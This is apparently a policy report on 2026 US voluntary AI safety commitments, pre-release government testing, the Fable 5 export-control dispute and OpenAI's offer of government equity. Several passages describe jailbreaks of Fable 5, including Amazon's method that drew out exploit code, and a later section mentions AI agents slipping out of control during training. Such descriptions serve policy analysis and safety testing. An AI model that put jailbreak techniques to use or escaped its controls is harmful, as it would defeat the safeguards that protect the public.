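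The force could recommend more than voluntary action. Under its reported charter, it will consider whether the law should require labs to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Such a rule would fill the gap in the accord's clause on hacking. But the force must also report on the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, objected that the plan lacked the congressional authorization needed to make it last. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity.

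For two months the accord had no timetable. On December 3, officials met the signatories and the White House announced dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- By December 31, 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

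Oddly, the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for minimum standards on the controls they will examine. The board committee may therefore have little to review in January beyond whether a team and an auditor are in place. CNA reports no consequence for missing a deadline.

The timing fits the theory that companies make voluntary efforts to head off stricter rules. The companies agreed to the dates a month after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, where a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require outside evaluation. But two months is not long for a new task force to arrange a timetable, and it might have arranged the same one after a Republican victory. Next year will provide a better test. If the FRONTIER Act stalls and the companies then let the audits lapse, fear of legislation will look like the main reason for the accord.

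### How far companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues split the eight promises made in 2023 into 30 smaller ones, using the text's own words, and gave each of the 16 signatories a one or a zero on each. A company got a one if it had published enough evidence of keeping that part of the pledge by December 31, 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 combinations independently and agreed on 75.6 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The two researchers disagreed partly because the White House had never defined what would satisfy the pledge.

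The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13 percent. The averages for each promise varied even more:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92 percent |
| Public reporting | 64 percent |
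| Research on risks to society | 55 percent |
| Sharing information | 53 percent |
| Testing for dangers | 35 percent |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35 percent |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34 percent |
| Protecting model weights | 17 or 23 percent |

The paper's two figures for protecting model weights differ only because Wang and colleagues score Palantir at zero in their text but at 100 percent in their detailed results. Protecting weights is the lowest-scoring promise under either figure. The high score for marking content overstates the companies' performance, because many of them make no models that produce sound or images and received full marks for a promise that did not apply to them. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84 percent.

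A company could have scored zero on a promise it kept, because only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its weights. The scores can also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for minimal steps. Meta, for instance, received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study therefore measures what companies disclosed better than how safely they behaved.

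Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep or helped sales. All 16 reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, because a company has to describe a product to sell it. All 16 had also joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the institute. They were also the only two to show that they had tested their models for every kind of risk on the White House's list.

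The study can't show whether signing changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's existing practices fitted the promises better. To measure the effect of a pledge, researchers would need to compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, or with their own conduct before signing.

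### Responsible Care

Such a comparison exists for the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical manufacturers' association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that committed member companies to codes of conduct on safety and pollution. In its early years it had no outside inspections and no explicit sanctions for companies that neglected the codes.

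King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used federal data on toxic emissions to compare chemical companies inside and outside the industry's Responsible Care programme. They found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members, and that companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong. Membership improved a company's reputation whether or not the company reduced its pollution, so a company could benefit while leaving the cost to others. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

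This finding is compatible with the evidence from Maxwell and colleagues that toxic emissions fell sharply without regulation. Companies can cut pollution because they fear a law, or because the public can see their emissions, even if a programme without sanctions adds nothing. The industry association eventually reached a similar view about the need for checks and made outside certification compulsory.

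The comparison with AI has limits, because a company can hide neglect more easily in an association of well over a hundred members than in an accord whose six signatories watch each other closely. The accord also starts with outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked. But King and Lenox could detect Responsible Care's failure only because federal law required plants to report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. No comparable federal requirement exists for AI models. If the audits stay private, an AI company could neglect its promises for years without researchers being able to tell.

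### What a pledge can do without a penalty

Supporters point out that pledges are fast. In 2023, companies made promises about testing and security two and a half years before California's law took effect. The speed advantage was smaller in 2026. Companies signed the accord in a day, but its first deadline is December 31, hours before the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Its main lead over those laws is on audits, which Illinois will not require until 2028.

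Pledges can also help companies agree on good practice. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry association, has published technical reports on how to implement the safety frameworks promised in Seoul. Its six members averaged 74 percent in the study by Wang and colleagues, against 41 percent for the other signatories. The members were also among the richest companies and those closest to the frontier, so the forum may explain little of the difference. A pledge can spread a practice only if companies know what it requires, and the 2023 text was often unclear.

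The best argument for pledges is that legislators can build on them. The Seoul pledge, for example, helped make safety frameworks normal, and California then required the frameworks that the major developers had already adopted. But California and New York dropped requirements for outside evaluation, which the companies had not promised in Seoul, and only Illinois will require it. If lawmakers tend to require what companies already do, the accord could make mandatory audits easier to pass, even if its signatories hoped for the opposite.

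The government may also be able to enforce some promises under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has used it against companies that broke public promises about privacy. Facebook settled such charges in 2012 and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating the settlement. A first case usually ends with an order to change the company's conduct, and heavy penalties follow if the company violates it.

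To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices. The 2023 signatories committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which is too vague for anyone to prove they broke it. A promise to hire an auditor by December 31 would be much easier to test. A company that told customers an independent auditor had checked its models, when none had, would run a serious risk of an FTC deception case.

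Clayton has said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing in AI, CNA reported in October. However, the FTC's chairman also helps lead the force that oversees the accord. An administration that offers the accord as an alternative to regulation has a reason not to publicize a signatory's breach. State attorneys general do not have that reason, and they can usually bring deception cases under their states' laws.

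Deception law does little when a company openly withdraws a promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026, and the revised policy no longer commits the company to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge was not a contract with any government, but it resembled Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not control. California's law would not prevent such a change either, since it lets a company revise its own framework.

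Anthropic had the second-highest score in the study by Wang and colleagues, so it had taken its promises more seriously than most, but it gave up the one that could have cost it the most. Its new condition is consistent with a lab that wants to be cautious but fears that a competitor will overtake it, and also with a lab that simply wants to keep selling. A binding rule could make every lab pause under the same conditions. Five of the leading labs signed the 2026 accord together and could have used it to promise such a pause jointly, but none of its four layers includes that promise.

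## Letting governments test models before release

Under a testing agreement, government employees examine a lab's model themselves, whereas each signatory of the 2026 accord will hire its own outside auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed government testing since 2024. In June 2026, both companies learned that the government they had allowed to test their models could also restrict one.

### What an agreement provides

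CAISI's agreements let it evaluate a model before release, assess it again afterwards and do research with the company. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that the public still could not use, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI.)

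Companies often give CAISI a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none. If an ordinary model refuses to write attack code, evaluators can't tell whether it could have written it. They can find out by testing a version without safeguards. Separately, they can try to get forbidden help from the version meant for customers. A trick that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works for a whole class of dangerous requests, such as hacking, while a narrow one works for a particular task.

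The tests focus on national security. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. A company can't easily buy such testing from a private evaluator, because officials may know from secret sources how foreign hackers work or which step in making a weapon is hardest.

NIST doesn't mention a duty to publish the results or a power to delay a release. It refers to "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides what to fix and when to launch.

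### From Bletchley Park to Executive Order 14409

At the AI summit in Bletchley Park, Britain, in November 2023, leading labs agreed to let governments test models before release. Politico reported the following spring that Britain's AI Safety Institute was struggling to get that access. Such an agreement has little practical effect until labs and governments settle which models it covers and how long before release testers receive them.

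A few days before the summit, President Biden had issued Executive Order 14110. It required companies to share safety test results with the government, including whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards, as Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* recounts. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Republicans and the industry called this an overreach, and Trump scrapped the reporting requirements after he took office in 2025.

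The voluntary agreements lasted longer. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST did not list the changes. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well.

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on May 21. He called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed Executive Order 14409 in private on June 2. BGR calls it a scaled-back version of the draft, but Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two nearly identical.

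The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with four steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, decides with a classified test which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
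3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. If a company planned to give its partners a model on September 1, officials could have it from August 2, and the public might wait until October. The order covers only hacking abilities. Officials still test for abilities related to biological or chemical weapons mainly through CAISI's agreements.

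Another clause states that this part of the order does not authorize a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for new models. Ten days later, the administration used a different law to take a model off the market.

### Anthropic's Fable, June 9 to July 1

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of companies that could use it to repair their own systems. It consulted US security agencies as it widened access, and the administration approved a list of 111 more organizations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that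 Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. By then the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls, and Anthropic was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, US officials, UK AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. On launch day, Xander Davies of UK AISI announced that his team had found a jailbreak within hours and, in two more days, extended it to some multi-step hacking tasks. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as claiming "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic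 responded to such concerns by saying that no tester had found a complete one.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had meanwhile found a jailbreak of their own and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that other labs' models worried him too.

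On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model, with possible criminal and civil penalties. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

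Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, June 16. Two days later Politico reported that the sides were working on a deal. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

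The two sides never agreed publicly on how serious the flaw was. Amazon's method got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited the vulnerability. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that every other model it tried, including several much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, the jailbreak alone hardly explains an emergency order, and the earlier quarrel over who could use Mythos probably mattered too.

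Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says Amazon's method would score low on the first measure. A source familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a standard might have prevented the export controls.

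### OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June 25 to July 9

The government approached OpenAI while Fable was still offline. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners at first. Axios called it the government's first request to an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

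OpenAI agreed, and the next day it announced a limited preview at the government's request, for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government" (MLex, *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request*, 2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026) go further, reporting that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model. Clearance gives officials a veto over who gets access, a decision the company keeps if it only shares a list.

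On Tuesday, July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The White House said the same day that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release the model. That night OpenAI announced a Thursday launch. On Wednesday Sam Altman called the talks "a very productive process" on television, and on July 9 OpenAI released the model to the public (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

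### What "voluntary" meant that summer

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| How | Export controls backed by penalties | A request |
| Public access withheld | June 12 to July 1 | June 26 to July 9 |
| Known change to the model or its safeguards | A new filter against the reported jailbreak | "Many changes", according to Altman |

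The White House's statement about GPT-5.6 was probably legally correct. No statute required OpenAI to get permission, and Trump's order disclaimed any licensing power. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form". But two weeks before OpenAI agreed to the request, the same administration had given a competitor 90 minutes to fix a model or withdraw it. The order's voluntary form mattered less after that, because OpenAI would have risked similar treatment by refusing.

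The White House also avoided responsibility by declining to call its decision an approval. If someone later used GPT-5.6 to help commit a serious attack, officials could say that the release was OpenAI's choice. OpenAI could still tell customers that it had consulted officials.

The government's legal position was weaker than its letter to Anthropic suggested. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that it stood on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed export powers for a model that people use over the internet without receiving a copy. Courts have also treated published code as protected speech. But a company whose main product is offline can't wait years for a court ruling, and Anthropic complied within five hours of receiving the letter.

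OpenAI may have been willing to wait anyway. A staged release gives defenders time to repair their systems, and a company gives up less by waiting when its closest rival's best model is unavailable. Altman's praise doesn't show whether OpenAI was willing, because he still needed the officials' goodwill for the next model.

### Whether testing changed the models

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it had fixed two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Smillie (2026) reported Altman's claim about GPT-5.6 in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, but without a list of the changes, outsiders can't judge whether they were important.

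Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks dangerous ones, and found that it stopped Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic made this change after a private company's discovery and a government order, so it is little evidence of the value of testing before release. American and British officials had both tested Fable before its launch, but their findings are not known to have changed the launch date or the safeguards.

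The clearest effect of government testing so far has been on when models are released. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview because the government asked for a staged release.

### Why companies agree to it

A company worried that its model is dangerous has good reason to want officials to test it, because they may spot a danger its staff missed and can warn hospitals or banks before release. Labs have also put resources into this testing. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside official testers, and computing power for government research. Keeping these promises requires money and staff time, although Anthropic did not publish amounts.

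Testing also gives a company something close to an official endorsement. Anthropic cited its work with the US government and UK AISI when it protested against the export controls, and cited CAISI's favorable opinion when it relaunched Fable. In both cases the company chose which findings to mention. The testing did not protect Anthropic from the Commerce Department, which ordered the restrictions even though CAISI is one of its offices.

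The evidence on whether labs were trying to avoid harsher measures differs between the early agreements and the later promises. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in August 2024, the month California's legislature passed SB 1047. They renegotiated their agreements and kept submitting models after the governor vetoed the bill and the reporting duties Biden had imposed ended. If they had mainly wanted to head off strict laws, they should have lost interest by then. This suggests they wanted early warning or official approval, but the agreements may also have demanded too little of them to be worth cancelling.

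In the summer of 2026, the labs' desire to protect themselves from officials became a much stronger motive. Anthropic published its new promises on the day the government lifted the controls, and OpenAI accepted its delay within two weeks of the order against Anthropic. Both companies acted soon after a threat and dealt directly with the officials who could end it.

Even in its protest, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in statute, which fits the federal agency its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. Such a law could block Anthropic's own models, so the request is some evidence of sincere concern. The law would also replace surprise ultimatums with rules a company can plan for.

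By July, Altman and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, had joined Amodei in calling for outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Critics quoted there fear regulatory capture, because the three companies already have the lawyers and security teams that certification would require, while start-ups would struggle. An exemption like those in California and New York would address much of that concern.

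### A testing office with little money

CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million in the summer of 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year to carry out its part of Trump's AI plan, according to Axios. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gave a lower budget figure of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The two American figures may count different things, but both are less than a fifth of the estimated need. The British institute's budget of roughly $80 million is close to the think tank's estimate for CAISI.

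The office has also lacked stable leadership. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump's order to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

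The US government's AI-testing unit no longer publishes its assessments of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials told the unit to pause public reports while agencies carried out the June order. In August, Congress began asking about the pause. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the unit's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the unit more money.

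OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the office more money and support. This may mean it wants rigorous testing, since a company that wanted only a government endorsement might prefer a weak tester. But OpenAI could also want a stronger office just to launch on time, because a small team may take longer to clear a model.

### What the framework has produced since August

The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but that officials wouldn't reveal what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Officials briefed invited companies the next day and had no plans to publish the text, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

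The order makes the hacking tests and the threshold secret, but not the framework itself. Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, since a developer that knew them could train its model to do well on them. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who may become a trusted partner, because early access lets a company repair its software before competitors can. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company that officials did not brief must also decide, without knowing the terms, whether to take part. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' warnings that Washington may be deciding who gets a head start. Stigler's theory gives reason to watch for this kind of advantage, although nobody outside the process can yet show that it exists.

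The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside government can catch its mistakes. The paper proposed that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Because these centres depend on government contracts, they would have less reason to please a developer than an auditor hired by that developer would.

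Government testers have since produced other work with separate origins. In October, under a partnership begun in 2025, CAISSI and the company Scale AI released a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for both harmless and harmful purposes. Scale AI ran the test on roughly 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

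On October 16, CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency also issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents slip out of control during training or testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists recommendations such as restricting an agent's network access, preserving evidence after an incident and reporting near-misses to the government. NIST presented the practices as part of the 2025 AI Action Plan rather than the June order. The government has published no evaluation and no list of covered models or trusted partners under the framework.

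## OpenAI's offer of shares to the US government

On July 2, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. OpenAI wanted other American AI companies to do the same. No law required such a gift. By early December neither side had announced an agreement.

### What OpenAI published and what unnamed sources said

OpenAI's published proposal is much vaguer than the reported offer. On April 6, 2026, the company released policy ideas for coping with very powerful AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). One was a Public Wealth Fund that would own long-term assets, including shares in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI did not explain where the fund would get its first assets, but suggested that policymakers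 and AI companies work that out together. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls all the ideas "early and exploratory".

Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes a more specific proposal from Sam Altman for a yearly tax on highly valued companies, equal to 2.5 percent of their market value and payable in shares. The tax would transfer far more than the gift reported in July. A fund that kept the shares would own more than 5 percent of each company within three years and more than a fifth after ten.

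Most of what the public knows about an actual transfer comes from anonymous sources. On June 4, NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported that Altman had pitched the idea to President Trump in early 2025 and raised it again with senior officials in the weeks before the article. The companies would hand over the shares voluntarily, and the government might use the returns to pay every household a dividend. When NOTUS asked OpenAI for comment, a spokeswoman pointed to the April paper.

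Trump confirmed the next day that he was considering something like this. "I have spoken to all of them," he said of the AI companies (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). But a source had told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing shares with the administration.

*Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that by mid-June two cabinet members favoured different plans for the shares. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, a new kind of investment account for children. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state. Executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly to the whole idea.

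The 5 percent figure comes from two people who spoke to the Financial Times. Reuters could not immediately verify their account, according to GMA Network's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration a 5% stake, FT reports*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1 to 5 percent. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI could offer a 5% stake to the US government* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the shares would carry voting rights and whether existing investors would bear the cost.

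The talks have produced little visible progress since. When TIME asked Trump around the start of October about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In late November he mused about a stake in Nvidia instead. Mint's article on those remarks, *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026), mentioned OpenAI's 5 percent offer only as a report from July.

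Congress may be the largest obstacle. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) predicted that a deal with the labs would need an act of Congress. The administration could accept shares more easily than it could pay citizens from them, because the Constitution requires a law to spend Treasury money. Republican senators were already doubtful in June, when Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called the proposal a "head-scratcher". Democrats will control Congress from January, and Bernie Sanders, a senator who votes with them, wants a stake ten times as large.

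### What 5 percent would be worth

At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 5 percent stake was worth $42.6 billion. In November, investors put in about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). At that valuation, the stake is worth $62.5 billion. The table divides these sums among 342 million US residents, assuming that a fund pays out 4 percent of its value each year, and includes two larger plans for comparison.

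| Holding | Value | Per resident | Yearly payment per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI, March valuation | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5 percent of OpenAI, November valuation | $62.5 billion | $183 | $7 |
| 5 percent of six large companies | about $800 billion | about $2,340 | about $94 |
| Sanders's proposed fund | $7 trillion | about $20,500 | about $820 |

The six-company estimate in Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. OpenAI would supply less than a tenth of the total, so the public's gain depends mostly on companies that have not agreed to take part.

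Even a payment of $7 a year depends on OpenAI having cash to distribute. In the first quarter of 2026, it spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Mueller that he expected no normal dividends from such companies "for a very long time". Without dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to pay anyone.

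Hill and Menke calculate that if the government sold a tenth of its original shares each year and the price rose 10 percent a year, the $800 billion in shares would yield about $1.4 trillion over a decade. That is roughly $410 per resident per year, but the fund would be empty at the end of the decade.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had a different model in mind, the Alaska Permanent Fund. Alaska owns much of the land its oil comes from and charges companies royalties for extracting the oil. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go into the fund, and the legislature cannot spend the principal. The fund invests around the world in shares, bonds and property. Its earnings help pay for the state budget and a yearly dividend to residents, which has been roughly $1,000 to $2,000 in most recent years.

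Alaska receives cash royalties every year that companies pump oil, and it can invest that money elsewhere. If the price of oil collapses, its fund still owns everything it bought earlier. A single gift of OpenAI shares would bring in no further money, and it could lose most of its value if a competitor overtakes OpenAI. Alaska also has fewer than a million people to pay.

### Other plans for sharing AI income

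Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. His bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on these companies' stock and put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund. The shares would carry voting rights, according to the news site SAN, and Sanders argues that the government could then block decisions that would harm Americans. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, also wants to take up to half of the companies' equity, and he told NOTUS that smaller gifts were "tip money". The tech companies strongly oppose the bill.

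David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes it for a different reason. He fears that a government that owned AI companies could use their systems to watch citizens and control what they read. His warning applies much more to a controlling stake than to a 5 percent stake without voting rights.

Anthropic has suggested a "digital dividend", which would pay Americans from taxes on the AI sector. Such a tax would raise money each year without giving the government shares in any company. Anthropic has also supported investment accounts for all citizens, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. Both proposals need legislation, so supporting them costs Anthropic nothing until Congress acts.

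In October Anthropic made a share commitment of its own. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) describes a fund that would receive 5 percent of Anthropic's shares if shareholders approve. The board could add 2 percentage points each time the company's value rose 50 percent above a baseline that Anthropic has yet to announce. With a baseline of $1 trillion, for example, the fund would start with $50 billion and could hold $105 billion once Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion.

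Anthropic will own the fund, however, and the public will have no legal claim on the money. The company had not decided who would benefit, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. This arrangement avoids the risk that officials misuse the shares, but it leaves the company to choose the beneficiaries.

The government, meanwhile, has become a shareholder in other industries. It has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is in the chip maker Intel, where the government agreed in August 2025 to pay $8.9 billion for nearly 10 percent of the company. Of that, $5.7 billion came from grants already awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure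 chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). A month earlier, the Pentagon had invested $400 million in MP Materials, a rare earths miner, for a stake of about 15 percent.

In both cases the company received public money for its shares. OpenAI would receive none, so anything it expects in return must be political support or future help. Intel was also under pressure. Days before the deal, Trump called on its chief executive to resign over past ties to China, then suggested the stake to him in person. OpenAI, by contrast, raised the idea itself.

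### Why OpenAI would give shares away

The gift would be expensive for OpenAI's owners. If the company issued new shares to the government, it would spend no cash, but an investor with 10 percent of the company would end up with 9.5 percent. Let *V* be OpenAI's value without the gift and *W* its value with it. Existing owners come out ahead only if

0.95 × *W* > *V*,

which means that the gift must raise the company's value by more than about 5.3 percent. At the November valuation that is roughly $66 billion. A stable relationship with Washington could plausibly be worth that much to a company whose next model officials might hold back. The gift could therefore share real wealth with the public and still be a good investment for OpenAI.

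Altman's record somewhat supports the generous explanation. He was interested in public shareholding before the disputes of summer 2026, and his idea of a yearly tax would have cost OpenAI far more than 5 percent. OpenAI also acknowledged in its April paper, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, that the gains from AI might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". But Altman may have wanted to please the president even before those disputes. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, so a pitch made early that year offered him assets for a project he already wanted. His officials dropped the project later that year.

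Public anger probably explains why both sides returned to the idea in 2026. Half of Americans feared that they or someone in their household could lose a job because of AI, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June. Trump said that the public would benefit from AI's success, and "by doing that, they're going to like it better." A payment of $7 a year would do little for someone who had lost a job, and investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. Still, a stake in every large AI company would be easier to explain to voters than a promise about auditors.

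Another possible purpose was to head off a worse deal. Sanders made his case for taking half of the companies in the same week that NOTUS revealed the talks, and Altman met him that Wednesday. Offering 5 percent voluntarily could weaken the argument for a compulsory 50 percent stake. Altman had pitched the idea more than a year earlier, so this cannot explain its origin, but it would have been a good reason to revive it.

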